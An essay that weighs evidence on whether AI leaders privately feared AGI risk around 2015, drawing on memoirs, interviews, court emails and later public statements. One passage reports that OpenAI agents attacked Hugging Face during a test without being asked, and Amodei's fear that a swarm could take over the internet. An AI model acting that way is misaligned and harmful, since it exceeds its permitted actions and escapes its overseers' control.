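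Musk testified in 2026 that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The claim was obviously useful to him in court, but it is easy to confirm because he said the same thing to an audience at MIT in 2014. Most of the other leaders left no such recording, and both memory and self-interest tend to skew their accounts towards early concern. A reader usually can't tell which has shaped a particular account.

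### Suleyman's memoir and interviews

In *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book about AI and synthetic biology, Suleyman and Bhaskar say technology leaders speak little about danger because of "pessimism aversion", a tendency, particularly among elites, to "ignore, downplay, or reject narratives they see as overly negative". On this account, many leaders avoided thinking about the danger before they could come to fear it, so they weren't hiding a fear.

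Suleyman illustrates this with two meetings. A few years after he co-founded DeepMind, he addressed a dozen founders, chief executives and technologists in a boardroom on the West Coast. He told them that AI might invade people's privacy, spread misinformation, produce new cyberweapons and put many people out of work. His last slide was a still from *The Simpsons* of townspeople charging with clubs and torches, and he warned that the pitchforks were coming for the makers of technology. He remembers blank stares, followed by objections that the economic statistics showed no sign of this and that AI would create new jobs.

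The second meeting was a university seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor argued that a single person could probably kill a billion people with an engineered germ. The others squirmed and raised objections, and everyone went out to dinner that evening. Suleyman writes that he stayed silent and joined in the jokes.

The boardroom talk is almost certainly the one Suleyman gave at SpaceX in August 2015, which the *New York Times* described a few months after his book came out. The newspaper's account agrees with his on the subject of the talk and on the objection about jobs, which it attributes to Page. Suleyman may have been one of its sources, so the two accounts may not be independent. But the newspaper reported that Musk agreed with Suleyman, while Suleyman remembers the room as "unmoved". He could easily have forgotten an ally, since he was writing a book about people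 who refuse to listen.

Suleyman's account of the seminar is more believable in one respect, because it makes him look bad. But the seminar was about biology, and he doesn't mention extinction in either version of the boardroom talk. So even if he remembers both meetings perfectly, they show technology leaders avoiding bad news in general rather than AGI risk in particular.

Pessimism aversion is also hard to tell from ordinary disagreement. Suleyman could see that the people in the boardroom dismissed him, but not why. Page and Schmidt may simply have thought that new industries would replace the lost jobs, as had happened before.

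Schmidt's endorsement at the front of the book is one sign of how much had changed by 2023. He had thought the worries raised at SpaceX were overblown, but he recommends the book as an "utterly unmissable guide". By then, a former chief executive of Google could praise a book of warnings with very little risk to himself.

Suleyman writes that he had made the case "many times over the last decade behind closed doors" that AI and synthetic biology might be impossible to contain. If so, he was one of the leaders who preferred to act in private, though his warning covered much more than AGI. The talk at SpaceX is the only one of these private warnings that has much confirmation from other sources.

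Suleyman's interviews from the same months clarify what worried him. In September 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that "the existential-risk stuff" had been a distraction from privacy, bias and other practical matters. *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* (Confino, 2023) reports that he also wanted governments to limit AI's ability to improve itself, and suggested that they might license it as they do the handling of anthrax. Self-improvement is the step that would start an intelligence explosion, so he was recommending a precaution against a risk he had called a distraction.

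While he was promoting the book, VentureBeat asked whether he would worry as much about AI if he didn't live among anxious people in Silicon Valley. He said he would, because "these things" had already troubled him in London almost fifteen years earlier, which would be around 2009, before DeepMind existed. He said hardly anyone but a few academics discussed them then. Someone who saw only this answer could easily take it as a claim to have feared AGI from the start.

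But "these things" is vague, and an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, suggests that Suleyman mainly meant misuse. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he says he has always felt like "the weirdo in the corner who's raising the alarm". He also says he is not among those who expect a machine to escape and deceive people. He feared that criminals and other small groups could use AI to do enormous harm. The interview's summary adds that he expected AI that pursues its own goals to become a legitimate concern in about eight to twelve years.

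These statements by Suleyman are consistent with each other and with his June 2015 talk in London, where he called existential fears preposterous. He probably did worry early, but his saying so is hardly any evidence that he worried about extinction, and it would be a misreading to count him among those who secretly feared it.

Suleyman also gave Wiblin a tactical reason for avoiding the subject. He said that when officials heard about superintelligence, they decided it was speculative and not for them. Even people who barely knew the term AGI, he said, had heard about Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the whole world into paperclips. He advised anyone who wanted to persuade officials to talk about misuse instead. Founders of AGI laboratories have rarely described choosing their words to avoid ridicule, as Suleyman did here. He also rejected the superintelligence argument, so he was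 at least not hiding a belief in it.

Suleyman's opinions also suited his business, though he may have been sincere. In 2023 he ran Inflection AI, which had a very large computer and planned to train models far larger than any then in use. When Wiblin asked whether he was speeding up a dangerous race, Suleyman replied that the main threat was powerful models spreading to everyone, and that training them at that scale was not in itself dangerous.

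### Mallaby's access to Hassabis

A biographer can check one person's memory against another's. For *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. He also interviewed rivals, academic mentors, business partners and an estranged co-founder. The Council employs Mallaby, so its praise of the book deserves little weight, but he interviewed an impressive range of people.

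In *The deep mind of Demis Hassabis*, a review for the *Business Standard*, Datta reports that Mallaby independently verifies and gives sources for almost every factual statement and quotation. He also warns of a kind of Stockholm syndrome, in which a writer with so much access comes to feel too much for his subject, and he finds Mallaby "almost uncritical" of Hassabis.

Footnotes support some claims better than others. Mallaby's account of Project Mario describes a proposed board of nine and a $1 billion offer from Hoffman. A careful writer can check such details because several people took part in the negotiations, which also produced documents. Motives are much harder to check. Mallaby writes that Hassabis's goal is "scientific enlightenment, not money or power". A footnote could show that Hassabis said this, or that his friends believe it, but not that it is true.

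Hassabis's conversations with his biographer took place over about three years, and the book came out in 2026, so most of them must have followed the release of ChatGPT. He was recalling his dealings with OpenAI when it was his main competitor and he knew how it had developed. He is also the best person to ask why DeepMind's founders wrote so mildly for Edge in 2015, but a biographer who admires him may not press him hard on it.

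Isaacson's biography of Musk is a useful comparison, since both biographers had long access to their subjects, who distrusted each other. The two men remember the SpaceX meeting very differently, but they agree that Musk attended, which is good evidence that he did. The emails of 2015 are a better source on the origins of OpenAI than either biography.

### Clinton and Russell as witnesses

Hillary Clinton had no AI company to defend when she wrote *What Happened*, her 2017 memoir of the presidential election. In it, she recalls coming home from every campaign visit to Silicon Valley more alarmed about AI. Her staff feared she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa, and she wonders whether she should have.

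Clinton published this only a year or two after the visits, when her memory was fresh, and five years before ChatGPT, when an early warning about AI would not have earned her much credit. Her account is therefore fairly good evidence that people in Silicon Valley were saying alarming things to a likely president in 2015 and 2016. But she doesn't say who they were. The people she names as having warned of an existential threat are Musk, Altman, Gates and Hawking, who had all done so in public. She may have heard the same warnings from them, or different ones from executives who never spoke openly. Clinton is the only person in her account who clearly held back for fear of looking silly.

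Russell knew the researchers personally. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that a kind of denialism was emerging in the field. He compares it to a bus driver speeding toward a cliff and assuring the passengers that the bus will run out of fuel first. His examples of this denialism include the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world.

Russell's account of his own early concern is credible, because the first edition of the textbook he wrote with Norvig, published in 1995, already asked what would happen if AI succeeded. Many of the remarks he collects in *Human Compatible* are also public, so readers can look them up. His explanation of why people made them is weaker evidence. He finds the argument for AGI risk convincing, and people who are convinced by an argument easily suspect others of having a motive for rejecting it. Some of his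 colleagues may instead have argued poorly because they had given the subject little thought.

ABC News reported that Musk's lawyers later hired Russell as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. A fee in 2026 can't have influenced a book from 2019, but it is a reason for some caution about his testimony. That testimony, as reported, dealt with the dangers of AI and of a race to build AGI, not with what anyone had believed in 2015.

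### The emails and the trial in *Musk v. Altman*

The emails from *Musk v. Altman* don't depend on anyone's memory, but they are a selection. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and its lawyers then choose the ones that help their client. A 2015 email was likely to become public only if it bore on OpenAI's promise to remain a charity and helped one side. A long exchange about extinction that mentioned neither money nor control might have met neither condition. Historians can therefore rely on the exhibits much more to show that someone wrote about a topic than to show that nobody did.

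Removing a name or a sentence can also change what a message seems to mean. While Hassabis's name was blacked out of the January 2016 exchange, readers could not know that the warning to Musk came from the head of a competing laboratory, and so could not take his expertise and motives into account. OpenAI's shortened quotation of Sutskever's reply also left out a motive. Many people read the emails in a compilation that a LessWrong user had made from court filings, as The Decoder noted, and some wording varies slightly between copies.

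The outcome of the trial adds almost nothing to what the emails show about 2015. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, a jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal. A question about competition law remained open after the verdict, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

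So the jurors never had to decide whose story was true, although both sides had asked them to. Musk's lawyer told them OpenAI could not win if they didn't trust Altman, and OpenAI's lawyer said no document or other witness supported Musk (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, 2026).

The trial was also a poor test of the founders' early fears because lawyers attack only the claims that hurt their clients. Oaths and cross-examination should make testimony more reliable than an interview, but Musk and Altman both maintained that they had founded OpenAI to develop AGI safely for humanity's benefit, so neither had much to gain from showing that the concern had been exaggerated. The judge also kept the wider subject out, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

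The emails' claims about DeepMind need separate treatment. Nando de Freitas, who worked at the lab, called most of them rubbish. The Decoder also quotes his complaint that DeepMind had opened its doors to Musk and others, who "abused our openness", which matches Hassabis's own grievance about the SpaceX meeting.

De Freitas was defending his former colleagues and himself, and he didn't say which statements were false. As a researcher, he also may not have known what the founders were negotiating with Google. But he is right about the main point. The emails are much better evidence about the people who wrote them than about the people they describe. When Musk wrote that DeepMind wanted one mind to rule the world, he gave first-hand evidence of his own fear but only second-hand evidence of DeepMind's plans.

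### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how differently a late claim and an early email should affect a reader's opinion.

Suppose a leader said nothing about AGI risk in 2015, and a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance he was privately worried. On that estimate, 30 out of 100 such leaders were worried and 70 were not. The reader then finds a new piece of evidence and asks how many leaders in each group would have produced it.

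| New evidence | Worried leaders who would produce it | Unworried leaders who would produce it | Times as likely if worried | New chance that he was worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2022, he claims to have worried in 2015 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 28 of 70 (40%) | 2 | 46% |
| An alarmed private email from 2015 | 9 of 30 (30%) | 1.4 of 70 (2%) | 15 | 87% |
| An alarmed email to someone he needs to impress | 9 of 30 (30%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 3 | 56% |
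| No alarmed email, although his papers are public | 21 of 30 (70%) | 68.6 of 70 (98%) | 0.7 | 23% |

In the first case, 52 leaders make the claim, and 24 of them, about 46%, were actually worried. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer. The starting odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Doubling them gives 0.86, which is a 46% chance. Multiplying them by 15 gives about 6.4, which is an 87% chance.

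A leader's later claim that he was worried about AGI is weaker evidence than an email he wrote in 2015, because many leaders who weren't worried would make the same claim. Some would misremember, some would want the credit, and some would be thinking of a different danger, as Suleyman apparently was. A leader writing an email in 2015 had much less reason to pretend, because he didn't know how AI would develop and would normally have expected only the recipient to read it.

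When a leader makes the same claim in a book and two interviews, the three should count as little more than one, because the same faulty memory or publicity tour could produce them all. A reader who treated them as independent, each twice as likely from a worried leader, would put the chance that the leader was worried too high, at 77%.

A lack of emails expressing worry is weak evidence that a leader wasn't worried, because most worried people would never put the worry in writing. In the last row, it lowers the chance that the leader was worried only from 30% to 23%. It should hardly lower that chance at all for Page and Schmidt, because most of their correspondence remains private.

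Even a private email can misrepresent what its writer believed. People write emails to get money, jobs or agreement, and they choose arguments that will appeal to the reader. Several of the emails that expressed the most alarm in 2015 and 2016 went to Musk, who was rich and famously afraid of AI. An unworried person who wanted his money would have had good reason to sound worried. If 10% of unworried leaders would write such an email, rather than 2%, the probability in the table that the writer was worried falls from 87% to 56%.

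Altman wanted Musk's backing when he emailed him in May 2015, so the email is weaker evidence of what he believed. But about three months earlier he had published blog posts about superhuman machines to an audience of start-up founders and investors, who were unlikely to reward him for them. Hassabis also had a motive to stress safety in January 2016, since it was the argument most likely to turn Musk against a policy that could help DeepMind's competitors. But he had already bargained with Google for an oversight board, which he probably wouldn't have done if he were only pretending to worry about safety.

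Private notes, at least in principle, aren't written for an audience. SFist reported that the trial made public some of the work journals Brockman kept at OpenAI. Someone writing in a journal may still flatter himself, but he isn't asking a reader for a donation. No similar notes by Page, Schmidt or Hassabis are public.

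## What the same people said once speaking cost less

Few of the leaders left private notes, but their later behaviour is further evidence of what they believed in 2015. Within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, it became respectable to talk about AGI and its dangers. Leaders who had kept quiet because of stigma should then have spoken up, while those who had never believed in the danger should have stayed unconcerned or explained what had changed their minds.

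### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The center explained in a preface that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously. Two researchers may both fear extinction but keep quiet because each thinks the other would laugh. A public list of names lets them see that others share their fear. Altman had expected something similar in June 2015, when he told Musk that more people would support a letter on regulation once it was published.

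The organisers had therefore designed the statement for people who were reluctant to speak publicly. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

Nine of the sixteen industry leaders from the earlier period are on the list: Hinton, Norvig, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Horvitz, Gates, Altman and Sutskever. Seven of them had signed the open letter of January 2015, and the other two, Gates and Altman, had given blunter warnings of their own that year. By 2023 the seven were willing to sign a statement that named extinction as a risk, rather than the "potential pitfalls" mentioned in the 2015 letter.

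The other seven leaders are not among the first fifty names on the list. Page, Schmidt, Brockman and Ng may still have signed, since the full list has hundreds of names. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) states that the leaders of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had not signed, which covers Zuckerberg and LeCun. AIwire (2023) remarked on LeCun's absence because Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, had both signed. Musk had already signed a different letter in March, which asked for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems.

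| Leader | Signed in May 2023 | On record before 2017 | After 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Yes | Private warning to Musk | Old worry, blunter public words |
| Legg | Yes | AI his "number one risk" in 2011 | Old worry, blunter public words |
| Altman | Yes | Public and private warnings | Old worry |
| Sutskever | Yes | Private agreement that openness could become unsafe | Old worry |
| Hinton | Yes | Pessimistic, but about a distant date | Much earlier dates |
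| Bengio | Yes | Thought the fear out of proportion | Described a change of mind |
| Suleyman | Yes | Called existential fears "preposterous" | Called them a distraction |
| LeCun | No | Dismissed the danger | Dismissed the danger |
| Zuckerberg | No | Thought a disaster far-fetched | Trusts companies to manage the risk |
| Ng | Not among the leading names | Thought it too distant to work on | Dismissed the danger |
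| Page | Not among the leading names | Welcomed digital successors, according to others | Appears to have said nothing in public |

The list of signatories is weak evidence of how likely each signer thought extinction was. Suleyman signed, and within months he was calling existential risk a distraction. Horvitz, a doubter in 2015, also signed. The two men may not have been inconsistent, because the statement gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can sincerely want governments to work on reducing it.

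LeCun and Ng fit the disbelief explanation best. On the day of the statement, LeCun wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet. Ng named pandemics, climate change and asteroids as the real threats, and wanted faster progress in AI to help deal with them. In 2015 an AI researcher could hold this opinion comfortably. By 2023 it set LeCun against his two closest peers, and he could have cited ChatGPT as a reason to change his mind without embarrassment. Both men had argued the point in public for years, which made it harder to back down, but their consistency more likely came from conviction than pride.

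### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton announced his resignation from Google on 1 May 2023, at 75. Metz (2023) reported in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that Hinton had signed neither of that spring's two open letters about AI, one requesting a pause and the other a warning from 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI. Hinton told Metz that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

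Hinton said on Twitter the same day that he had left so that he could talk freely about the risks, not to attack Google, as some readers had concluded from this, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*. He also told *MIT Technology Review* that as long as Google paid him, he couldn't discuss AI safety without worrying about the company's business, according to Fortune (2023).

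Hinton's job made him more guarded about AGI risk, as an interview from before his resignation shows. In the interview, which CBS broadcast on 25 March, he was asked whether he shared the fear that AGI could be massively dangerous. "I do a bit," he replied, according to a transcript quoted in the LessWrong post *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*. Asked about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said that it was "not inconceivable" and that he would say no more. In early May, after he had resigned, he was asking "How do we survive that?", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. The same week, he told a conference that he was "sounding the alarm", according to MIT Sloan.

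The two sets of remarks were about five weeks apart, and OpenAI had released GPT-4, the strongest public system of that spring, before CBS broadcast the first. New evidence therefore can't easily explain the change in tone. He may have thought harder about the danger in those weeks, but more likely he spoke differently because he had stopped working for Google. If so, loyalty to his employer had softened what he said without silencing him, since he was still working there when he conceded on national television that extinction was possible.

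He also gave technical reasons for changing his forecasts. He had long believed that computer models were weaker than the brain. When Google and OpenAI began training networks on huge quantities of text, he thought the results were impressive but inferior to the way people handle language. In 2022, as the systems became much larger, he began to suspect that what was going on inside them was "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain". He was struck that thousands of copies of one model could each study something different and share the results instantly, which people can't do.

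Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Smithsonian Magazine gave his new estimate as five to twenty years. Fortune reported that he later told CBS AGI could arrive in ten years or less.

He had already been pessimistic when he spoke to Bostrom in 2015, so he mostly changed his mind about how soon the danger would arrive. He was less consistent about regret. He told Metz that a part of him now regretted his life's work. But in a question-and-answer session that the blogger paserbyp (2023) reposted that week, he said he had no real regrets, because until very recently he had thought the existential danger was a long way off.

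Hinton's restraint at Google in 2023 is poor evidence about his restraint in 2015. By 2023 Google was competing with OpenAI to release chatbots, so a warning from its most famous researcher could have hurt a product. In 2015 Google had no such product, and Hinton let the *New Yorker* print his gloomiest remarks.

### New freedom or new evidence

ChatGPT made AGI risk a respectable subject and also gave people a reason to worry about it. A leader who first spoke about the risk in 2023 may have felt freer to voice an old worry, or may have become worried because of the new evidence. His public statements would be much the same in either case.

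At a *Wall Street Journal* conference in May 2023, Schmidt said that AI posed an existential risk, by which he meant that a great many people might be harmed or killed, citing cyberattacks and new kinds of biology. He had left Google by then, so he may have been speaking more freely. But in 2015 he had said only that there was no need to worry for the next ten to twenty years, and eight of those years had passed. Without a private document from the earlier period, outsiders can't tell whether he was already worried in 2015 or became worried later.

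A few leaders are on record as having expressed concern privately years earlier. Hassabis privately warned Musk in January 2016, so the systems of the 2020s can't have caused his worry. His signature in 2023 therefore looks like the public expression of a belief he already held.

The test doesn't identify why Hassabis hadn't stated it as plainly before. Fear of ridicule would explain the change, because ridicule had become less likely by 2023. A preference for acting privately would explain it equally well, because Google had refused DeepMind's independence two years earlier, leaving little to protect by keeping quiet. A strict rule from Google is less plausible. Although Hinton left Google to speak freely, Hassabis signed the statement while running Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika signed it as a senior vice-president at the parent company. In February 2025 Hassabis told Axios,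 in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, that a race would make AI harder to keep safe, and that international rules were needed but getting harder to agree on.

Sutskever's reply in the same exchange and Legg's public answers on LessWrong also show that both men were concerned about AGI risk before the chatbots came out. Altman and Musk had spoken publicly about it all along.

Norvig and Page left no comparable private record. Bengio is a counterexample, because he says he changed his mind. As late as early May 2023, AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that neither Bengio nor LeCun quite agreed with Hinton. Bengio signed the extinction statement later that month.

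### The appeals of 2026

By 2026 some leaders were not only acknowledging the danger but asking the industry to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Schulman, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ten years earlier, said he signed partly because it would help establish common knowledge. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Hassabis published an essay that month proposing an industry body that would test the most powerful models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

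The most prominent appeal came from Dario Amodei, another co-author of "Concrete Problems", who by then ran Anthropic. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was convinced because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

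He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. He then wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

His competitors answered within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed ninety minutes later, and that evening Hassabis called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. Altman had also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

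All four men spoke despite having a great deal of money at stake, so commercial pressure by itself doesn't keep leaders quiet. But speaking may have put little of that money at risk. A company loses ground to its competitors if it slows down alone, but it may lose nothing by calling for everybody to slow down. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares after two profitable quarters.

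Fear of regulation had given AI leaders a reason to avoid discussing AGI risk in 2015, but by 2026 it could also prompt them to raise it. Berkowitz wrote that congressional elections were 51 days away, that legislators thought cracking down on AI would win votes, and that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't slow down voluntarily, people would know the appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

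Zuckerberg declined to join them. He argued that each company had enough reason to make its own models safe, because customers wouldn't want agents that ignored their instructions and companies could be liable for harm. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that Zuckerberg gave Meta's Muse model as an example. Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. He also wanted companies to use most of their computing power for products instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

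This is close to his position in 2016. He had many chances in the ten years between to reveal a hidden fear, but he expressed only more faith in engineering and markets. His position also suits a company that was trying to catch up. On 13 October, Forlini (2026) described him as an accelerationist in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* and noted that a coordinated slowdown fails if one party won't comply.

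Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the 2015 open letter. By the spring of 2026, he was calling apocalyptic warnings dangerous and accusing AI chief executives who gave them of having "a god complex", according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. A slowdown in AI would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. The 2015 letter didn't mention catastrophe, so he may not have changed his mind.

None of this can show what commercial pressure did in 2015. By 2026, other leaders had already spoken, voters were worried, and there were recent accidents to point to. A DeepMind founder writing for Edge had none of those advantages, and he would have been describing a machine that nobody knew how to build. Recruitment had changed too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic had recruited joined because of some responsible practice,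 and that competitors became interested in the practice once they heard this. In 2015, Brockman had to guess whether talk of danger would attract researchers or put them off.

### What leaders have said about their own silence

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that the extinction statement was a kind of coming out for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. The Center's preface would lead readers to expect this explanation, and Hendrycks had probably spoken to many of the signatories. But he didn't name the leaders or say how long they had been worried, so he may have meant people who became alarmed in 2022 and said nothing publicly for six months.

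Hinton's account is more useful because he was describing his own conduct. He held back out of consideration for his employer, and he had thought the danger was decades away. The first reason applies to his last weeks at Google, and perhaps somewhat longer. Only the second applies as far back as 2015, and it explains why he felt no urgency, not why he would have concealed anything. Bengio said he had avoided looking at the arguments. Suleyman said he steered officials away from superintelligence because they stopped listening when he raised it.

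Amodei has explained why he didn't support slowing down in 2023. He thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Ng made much the same argument in 2015 when he compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, although Ng, unlike Amodei, doubted the danger. A leader who accepted the risk in 2015 could have reasoned the same way and concluded that there was nothing useful to say yet.

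Amodei also wrote in November 2026 that the lack of easy answers had once left him with the "haunting" question of whether to work in AI at all. "Concrete Problems" confirms that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, but not that the question haunted him, because he and his co-authors deliberately used examples such as vases and mops. An equally direct account from Hassabis would be better evidence, because it could be checked against his email to Musk, which shows what he was leaving out in public.
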